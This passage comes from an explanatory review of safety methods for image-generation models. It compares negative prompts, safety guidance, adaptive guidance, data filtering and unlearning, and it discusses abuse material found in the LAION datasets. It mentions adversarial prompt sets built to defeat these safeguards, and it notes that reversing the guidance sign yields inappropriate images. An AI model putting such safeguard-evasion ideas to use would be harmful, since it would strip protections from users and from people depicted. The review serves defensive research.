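Negative prompts did much worse on violence. Choi and colleagues used the negative prompt "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded" against three versions of Ring-A-Bell aimed at violent images, and scored the results with Q16. The share of images classed as unsafe fell from 0.992 to 0.760 on one version, from 0.964 to 0.628 on another, and from 0.972 to 0.744 on the third. Q16 tends to flag harmless images, but that explains only part of this, because their own method reduced the share to between 0.25 and 0.30 under the same classifier. They did not test SLD on these prompts.

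### The cost to image quality

Schramowski and colleagues found that SLD raised FID from 14.4 to 18.8. They still claim in the abstract that it has "no adverse effect on overall image quality or text alignment", relying on users who judged the images and did not object. Han and Lee give nearly the same FID figures for SLD Max on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Other papers report larger increases, from 25.0 to 36.5 for SLD in *Decoupled Safety Control* and from 19.4 to 33.9 for SLD Max in Yu and Moon's tests.

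The absolute FID values aren't comparable across studies, because FID depends on how many images researchers use and what they compare them with. Choi and colleagues compared each method's images with those of the unmodified model, so their FID reflects how much the images changed more than how good they are. Still, FID increases in every study, by about 30% to 75%.

In HEIM, crowdworkers rated how realistic the images looked and how well they matched the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a win rate of 0.88 on realism and 0.69 on matching the prompt, compared with 0.64 and 0.38 for SLD Max. Because win rates rank the 26 models against each other, a large drop can reflect a small drop in the ratings, but the results still cast doubt on the claim of no adverse effect. The milder SLD settings did better, and Weak scored slightly above the original model on realism.

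SEGA and a negative prompt differ little in general image quality. Yu and Moon measured an FID of 23.4 for SEGA and 24.7 for the negative prompt, with identical CLIP scores. Both FIDs come from images generated from harmless captions, which an ideal safeguard would leave unchanged.

### Adjusting the push to the image

All of these methods use a strength fixed in advance, so they disturb harmless images and may still be too weak for harmful ones. Several newer methods measure how much unwanted content is emerging during generation and set the strength accordingly.

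Choi and colleagues' method, Concept Removal Guidance, uses the same three noise estimates as SLD. At each step it computes

presence = ‖eₚ − e₀‖² − ‖eₚ − eₛ‖²

where ‖ ‖² is a squared distance, the sum of the squared differences over all components. The first term is large when the prompt takes the image far from the model's default. The second is small when the prompt takes it close to what the unwanted text would produce. A high score therefore means that the prompt is steering strongly and that it is steering towards the unwanted content.

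The method multiplies this score by k/2, where k sets how much the current step counts, and adds a weighted average of the scores from earlier steps. If the total is no higher than a threshold τ, it leaves the estimate alone. Otherwise it subtracts w(eₛ − e₀), where

w = (total − τ) / (k‖eₛ − e₀‖²)

This is the smallest change that brings the total back down to τ. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply w by 1.8 because they found a larger change more reliable.

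The invented numbers from the first section show the effect. With e₀ = (0, 0), eₚ = (1, 0.5) and eₛ = (0.1, 1), the two squared distances are 1.25 and 1.06, so presence is 0.19. If we ignore earlier steps and the factor of 1.8, and set τ to zero, w is 0.094. The estimate moves from (1, 0.5) to about (0.99, 0.41), which is equally far from the default and the unwanted text. For a tamer prompt with eₚ = (1, 0.1), presence is −0.61, so the method does nothing. A negative prompt would subtract the same multiple of (0.1, 1) in both cases.

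On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this method cut the rate of unsafe images on P4D to 0.026, compared with 0.338 for the ordinary negative prompt. Its FID was also lower, at 36.1 compared with 51.7. Most of the protection for harmless images comes from the threshold τ. When Choi and colleagues set τ to zero, FID rose to 52.1, about the same as for the negative prompt. Raising τ to 45 lowered FID to 31.2 but increased the rate of unsafe images on MMA-Diffusion from 0.079 at zero to 0.214.

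The method is slower, taking 4.8 seconds per image instead of 3.2, and its settings need retuning for each model. The comparison is also slightly biased in the method's favor, because Choi and colleagues picked their seven terms by checking which ones registered most strongly on images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of the sets they then tested on. With Grok's words, the scores rose to 0.053 and 0.271, still well below the negative prompt's.

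Over the first ten of 50 steps, Yu and Moon's SP-Guard measures how closely the prompt's direction matches the unwanted text's direction. It uses that single estimate to scale the safety guidance for the rest of the run. Like SEGA, it acts only on the largest components, in this case the top tenth. On I2P it left 11.2% of images unsafe, about as few as SLD Strong, but it changed the pictures less and had an FID of 20.8, compared with 25.8 for Strong.

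*Decoupled Safety Control* adds a controller to an existing method such as SLD. At each step the controller chooses between a strong correction, a gentler one that protects the rest of the prompt, and no further correction. Adding it to SLD reduced the proportion of unsafe images on MMA-Diffusion from 0.881 to 0.169 and improved FID from 36.5 to 32.7, still well above the unmodified model's 25.0.

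Chang and colleagues instead adapt the negative prompt while the image is being generated. Ten times per image, a model that interprets images checks a preview and writes a negative prompt for any inappropriate content it finds. At a strength of 20, this left 11.3% of P4D images unsafe, compared with none for a fixed negative prompt, but it barely changed the CLIP score. The repeated checks bring the time per image to about 30 seconds, compared with 12 for a fixed negative prompt.

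Each method's developers also ran its tests, usually against older methods at a single setting. The improvement over fixed guidance is probably real, since it is large and separate groups have found it. It is much less clear which adaptive method is best.

### Newer models

Negative prompts and safety guidance also reduce unsafe images on some newer models. Choi and colleagues tested negative prompts on SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, and on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. On P4D, the unsafe share fell from 0.748 to 0.205 on SDXL and from 0.675 to 0.139 on Stable Diffusion 3, both lower than the 0.338 on version 1.4. Han and Lee tested SLD Max on Stable Diffusion 3, where the unsafe share fell from 0.44 to 0.24 on I2P prompts and from 0.52 to 0.25 on attacked ones. Stable Diffusion 3 predicts the direction from noise to image instead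 of the noise itself, but it still makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, so the same subtraction works.

These methods are harder to apply to FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open model from Black Forest Labs. Its developers trained it to imitate the result of guidance in a single pass, with the guidance scale as an input. It normally makes one prediction per step, so there is no unconditioned estimate for a negative prompt to replace. A user could run the network again with the unwanted text and with an empty prompt, then subtract the difference as SEGA does, but this would take roughly three times the computation. Those predictions also have guidance built into them, so settings tuned on older models may not suit them. It is still unclear whether SLD, SEGA or negative prompts work well on FLUX.1-dev.

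Tests of other safeguards suggest that the good results on Stable Diffusion 3 are weak evidence about FLUX.1-dev. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, adapted four existing methods to FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and tested them on I2P. SAFREE reduced the share of unsafe images on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 45.7% to 36.8%, but on FLUX.1-dev it raised the share from 24.7% to 30.1%. Xue and colleagues were promoting their own method and may not have found the best settings for the others. Even so, a safeguard that helps on one recent model can evidently increase unsafe images on another.

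## Whether a model must know inappropriate content to avoid it

Brack and colleagues argue in their 2023 comparison that there can "be Value in Reflecting the World's Ugliness", partly because of how guidance works. Negative prompts and safety guidance both subtract the difference between the noise estimate for an unwanted text and the model's default estimate. If a network had never learned what the text describes, that difference would not provide a useful direction for guidance. For this reason, Schramowski and colleagues had already advised developers not to remove all potentially inappropriate images from their training data.

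Filtering the training data is also less flexible than instructing the model. A developer who filters has to choose one definition of "inappropriate" before training, and that definition then applies to everyone who uses the model. An operator can edit a list of unwanted terms in seconds, so the same model can serve both a four-year-old and an artist who paints nudes. Brack and colleagues add that norms change, and that OpenAI's researchers had seen large-scale filtering hurt a model's performance in other ways. They conclude that instructing a model trained on unfiltered data works better than relying on filtering alone.

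The point about flexibility is hard to dispute, but flexibility doesn't require unfiltered data, because an operator can also guide a filtered model. The point about knowledge is an empirical claim, and the obvious reply is that a model that can't draw something needs no guidance to avoid it. Filtering would backfire only if the model could still produce the content but no longer connected it with the words used to suppress it.

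### Where the "ugliness" comes from

In slides for a 2023 conference talk, Schramowski and colleagues quote a remark that it is a fantasy to feed AI systems "the world's beauty, ugliness, and cruelty" and expect them to reflect only the beauty. They credit it to *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), an audit of LAION-400M, a collection of about 414 million captioned web images. The remark appears instead in an earlier paper, *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020), which cites Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology* for it. The 2021 audit contains only a related question about whether building general AI must mean "feeding models with the online world's ugliness".

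Both papers treat the inappropriate content as a reason to clean up datasets. Prabhu and Birhane recommend removing pornographic and non-consensual pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers. The Darmstadt group accepts that a model reflects what its developers train it on, but finds a use for what the model has learned.

### Stable Diffusion with and without filtering

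Brack and colleagues' main evidence comes from different versions of Stable Diffusion. The developers trained versions 1.4 and 1.5 on unfiltered data. For 2.0 they rigorously filtered out explicit pornography, and for 2.1 they continued training 2.0 with a more lenient filter. These are the shares of images flagged on I2P's sexual prompts:

| Version | Training data | No mitigation | SEGA | Negative prompt |
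|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Unfiltered | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 2.0 | Strictly filtered | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2.1 | Strictly, then leniently filtered | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Going from 1.5 to 2.0 lowers the score by 6 percentage points, while adding SEGA to 1.5 lowers it by 24. On these figures, guidance clearly lowers the score more than filtering does.

The same figures don't support the idea that a model needs exposure to be guided well. SEGA removes about 83% of the flagged images on both 1.5 and 2.0, and a negative prompt removes a little over 70% on both. If filtering had made the model worse at representing nudity, guidance should have removed a smaller share on 2.0. Version 2.0 may still have learned a lot about nudity, because the filter targeted only explicit material and was not applied to the training data for the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers the image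 generator can use. Version 2.1 was trained on more explicit images than 2.0 and scores one point lower, which fits the exposure argument, but the gap is small and 2.1 also had more training.

Version 2.0 also came with a new text encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Schramowski and colleagues ran I2P on both versions, and the sexual score fell from 0.35 in version 1.4 to 0.29 in 2.0. But harassment rose from 0.34 to 0.40 and hate from 0.40 to 0.44, although the filter targeted neither. Changes unrelated to the filter can evidently shift a category's score by as much as the filter seemed to.

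Filtering had a much larger effect on another test in the same paper. With prompts made of a nationality and the word "body", the share of nude images fell from 0.36 on version 1.4 to 0.12 on version 2.0. SLD reduced the share on version 1.4 to 0.09, a little lower than filtering achieved. Brack and colleagues leave this result out when they write that filtering reduced inappropriate content "only slightly".

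Differences in scoring probably explain much of the disagreement. Only NudeNet scored the images for the nationality prompts, and it counted exposed genitalia, which is close to what the filter had removed from the data. On I2P, Q16 can also flag images for other objectionable content, which a pornography filter does not address.

Applying SLD to the filtered model reduced nudity further, from 0.12 to 0.06, so combining filtering with SLD can reduce nudity more than filtering alone. SLD removed half of the filtered model's nude images, compared with three quarters on version 1.4. This smaller reduction would be expected if the filtered model had a weaker representation of nudity for SLD to use, but the images left after filtering may also have been harder cases or images that NudeNet wrongly classified as nude.

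### Training one model on different data

A cleaner test changes only the training data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), including three of the four researchers who ran the 2023 comparison, carried out such a test in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model several times on about 8 million images, all made by other image generators. An automatic classifier labelled 1.2% of the images unsafe. The researchers removed these for one model, kept them for another, and duplicated them for two more. They then generated 10,000 images with each model, using 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones.

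| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering reduces unsafe images modestly, and only with adversarial prompts. With the safe prompts, about 1% of every model's images were unsafe. Filtering also did not measurably reduce image quality or how well images matched their prompts, which makes side effects less of a concern, at least when a developer removes only about one image in eighty.

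The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Doubling the training time at a fixed proportion of 0.6% made almost no difference.

The model whose training data contained no flagged images still produced 16.6% unsafe images, the most relevant figure for the 2023 argument. Images the classifier missed can't account for much of this. When the researchers discarded every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 14.7% of the collection, and repeated the training, the model still produced 13.6% unsafe images. With real web photographs, filtered by the original classifier, the figure was 23.1%. The researchers suspect that the model combines things it has learned separately. For example, a model that has learned to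 draw people, knives and red liquid can presumably draw a stabbing without having been trained on a picture of one.

This confirms Brack and colleagues' claim that filtering alone isn't enough, but it also weakens their reason for wanting unfiltered data. If a model can learn from harmless pictures how to draw unsafe scenes, it may well have learned enough for guidance to steer it away from them. This is still a guess, because the figures come from models run without guidance. Someone could test it by applying SEGA with the same unwanted text to the 0% and 9.6% models and comparing the share of unsafe images it removes from each. The test wouldn't require new training, because Friedrich and colleagues have released the models to researchers.

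Later training can undo the benefit of filtering. Fine-tuning the 0% model on a small set of entirely safe photographs raised its unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points, about twice the reduction from removing the unsafe images.

### MultiFusion and the text encoder

MultiFusion had the lowest scores in the 2023 comparison. With SEGA applied to both models, the classifiers flagged 4% of MultiFusion's images and 12% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's. Brack and colleagues say that the two models share an image generator and that the key difference is MultiFusion's stronger text encoder. They infer that a model that understands language better is easier to instruct.

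Bellagente, Brack and colleagues (2023) built MultiFusion by replacing Stable Diffusion's encoder with one based on a language model, which they had trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar representations. They kept the image generator's weights fixed except in the cross-attention layers, which connect the text to the picture, and retrained those to work with the new encoder. The generator therefore kept nearly everything it had learned from unfiltered data.

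The inference is plausible. SEGA reduced MultiFusion's flagged images to about 13% of their original number, compared with 32% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a better starting point doesn't fully explain the low score. But other explanations also fit. In a human evaluation by Bellagente and colleagues, when text prompts asked for two coloured objects, such as a red apple and a yellow banana, MultiFusion drew both 36% of the time and Stable Diffusion 45%. A model that omits requested objects will sometimes omit inappropriate ones. I2P may also favour MultiFusion, because Schramowski and colleagues chose the prompts by looking at images from Stable Diffusion, and MultiFusion's new encoder represents the same words differently.

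AltDiffusion, the other model with a replacement encoder, showed no such benefit. With SEGA, 35% of its flagged images remained, about the same share as for Stable Diffusion 1.4. This doesn't refute the explanation, because AltDiffusion's encoder is a multilingual version of the original type and not a large language model, but it leaves MultiFusion as the only supporting example. MultiFusion differs from the other models in several ways, so its result can suggest that the encoder matters but can't show which property of the encoder is responsible.

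*No Safe Dose* provides better evidence that the encoder matters. When Friedrich and colleagues trained the 0% model with SafeCLIP, an encoder that other researchers had adjusted for safety, unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. That is a larger improvement than removing all the flagged images had produced. However, SafeCLIP's developers altered how it represents unsafe text, whereas MultiFusion's supposed advantage is that it understands such text well. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the image generator should be trained on inappropriate pictures.

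Bellagente and colleagues withheld MultiFusion's weights because they assumed that it shared Stable Diffusion's problems and that its extra abilities would make them worse.

### Guidance after unlearning

Unlearning is another way to examine the premise, because it tries to remove knowledge a model already has. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) started with four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had gone through unlearning at different strengths. They added either SLD at its Medium setting or SAFREE, using unwanted terms specific to nudity or violence. They tested nudity with 95 hostile prompts from Ring-A-Bell and violence with 150 of the worst prompts from I2P.

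They also tried replacing the written terms with a learned embedding, a list of numbers that takes the place of a word. To find it, they generated harmful images with the original model and added noise to them. They then kept the unlearned model's weights fixed and adjusted the embedding c to minimise

‖ε − ε(z, c, t)‖²

where ε is the noise they added, z is the noisy image, t is the step, and ε(z, c, t) is the model's estimate of the noise. An embedding that makes this error small represents what the harmful images have in common, as the unlearned model sees it. The search takes about 15 minutes per model.

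The table gives the share of images that the classifiers judged safe.

| Unlearning | Nudity: no guidance | SLD, written terms | SLD, learned embedding | Violence: no guidance | SLD, written terms | SLD, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 90% | 95% | 100% | 61% | 56% | 62% |
| Strong | 93% | 94% | 98% | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| Moderate | 72% | 72% | 99% | 61% | 76% | 88% |
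| Weak | 44% | 48% | 94% | 19% | 58% | 76% |

Written terms barely helped against nudity, and SAFREE reduced the share of safe images on two of the four models, in one case from 93% to 84%. Shin and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning trains a model not to respond to the very words that guidance relies on. The model still contains the content, which is why the learned embedding works. When used as a prompt for the original Stable Diffusion, that embedding produces a harmful image.

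The paper's title overstates its findings, though. On violence, written terms tripled the share of safe images for the weakly unlearned model and raised it by 15 percentage points for the moderately unlearned one. This fits the 2023 premise, since guidance helped most where the model had forgotten least. The nudity results are less informative than they look. Unlearning can't fully explain them, because SLD Medium does poorly on Ring-A-Bell even without it. On ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4, Yu and Moon found only a modest drop in the unsafe share, and Choi and colleagues found a slight increase.

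The learned embedding changes pictures more than written terms do, and finding it requires a collection of harmful images. Even so, it was worth using in at least some cases. For nudity, the weakly unlearned model with a learned embedding was slightly safer than the strongly unlearned model alone, and its pictures stayed slightly closer to the originals.

These results support a narrow version of the premise, that guidance needs some representation of the unwanted content and the text given to it has to activate that representation. They also provide an example of the middle case, in which a model can still produce the content but no longer responds properly to the words for it. However, unlearning caused this by changing how a trained model responds to certain words. Filtering removes pictures before training and doesn't necessarily have the same effect. The results for Stable Diffusion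 2.0 suggest that it doesn't, at least when the filter is incomplete.

### What unfiltered data costs

A model trained on unfiltered data also learns which groups of people tend to appear in pornography. Schramowski and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion's training data for the 100 images closest to "japanese body" and found that 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across fifty countries. The model reproduced this association in the images it generated.

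SLD at its Strong setting cut nudity from over 75% to 12% of the images for Japan, and from 35% to 9.25% on average. Japan's rate fell from more than twice the average to about 1.3 times the average. But the ranking of countries stayed partly the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.52 between the results with and without SLD, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that someone still has to identify such biases in advance and reduce them in the data.

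Filtering inappropriate images out of a dataset this large is difficult. In LAION-400M, Birhane and colleagues found 34,516 entries whose captions contained "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. A crude list of sexual terms matched 11,782 of them, or 34%. The list included "hot" and "adult", so it probably caught some innocent entries. But only 164 of the matches were labeled unsafe in the dataset, and another 2,291 were labeled uncertain. A developer who removed only the entries labeled unsafe would probably have kept most of the pornography.

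Safety guidance also protects only people who leave it on, since anyone running an open model can remove it. Schramowski and colleagues warn that reversing its sign would make the same method generate inappropriate content. This would work better with a model that has learned more about such content.

The case for keeping inappropriate data fails when the images are illegal. Birhane and colleagues warned in 2021 that collections scraped from the web contain images of sexual abuse, and pointed out that even a rate of 0.1% would mean a million such images in a dataset of a billion. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the dataset they audited, responded by labelling suspect images in its successor, LAION-5B, but left them in for users to decide about. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B.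 Outside organisations had confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed.

No deployment needs a more permissive standard for child sexual abuse images, so flexibility is not a reason to keep them in the training data. Copying them also harms the children shown, whatever a model later generates, and guidance can't undo that. But removing them doesn't solve the whole problem. If models combine things they learned separately, as Friedrich and colleagues suspect, a model that knows both children and adult pornography might still produce abuse images without having seen any. That is a reason to filter out legal pornography too when a model will depict children, and to keep using guidance even on a filtered model.
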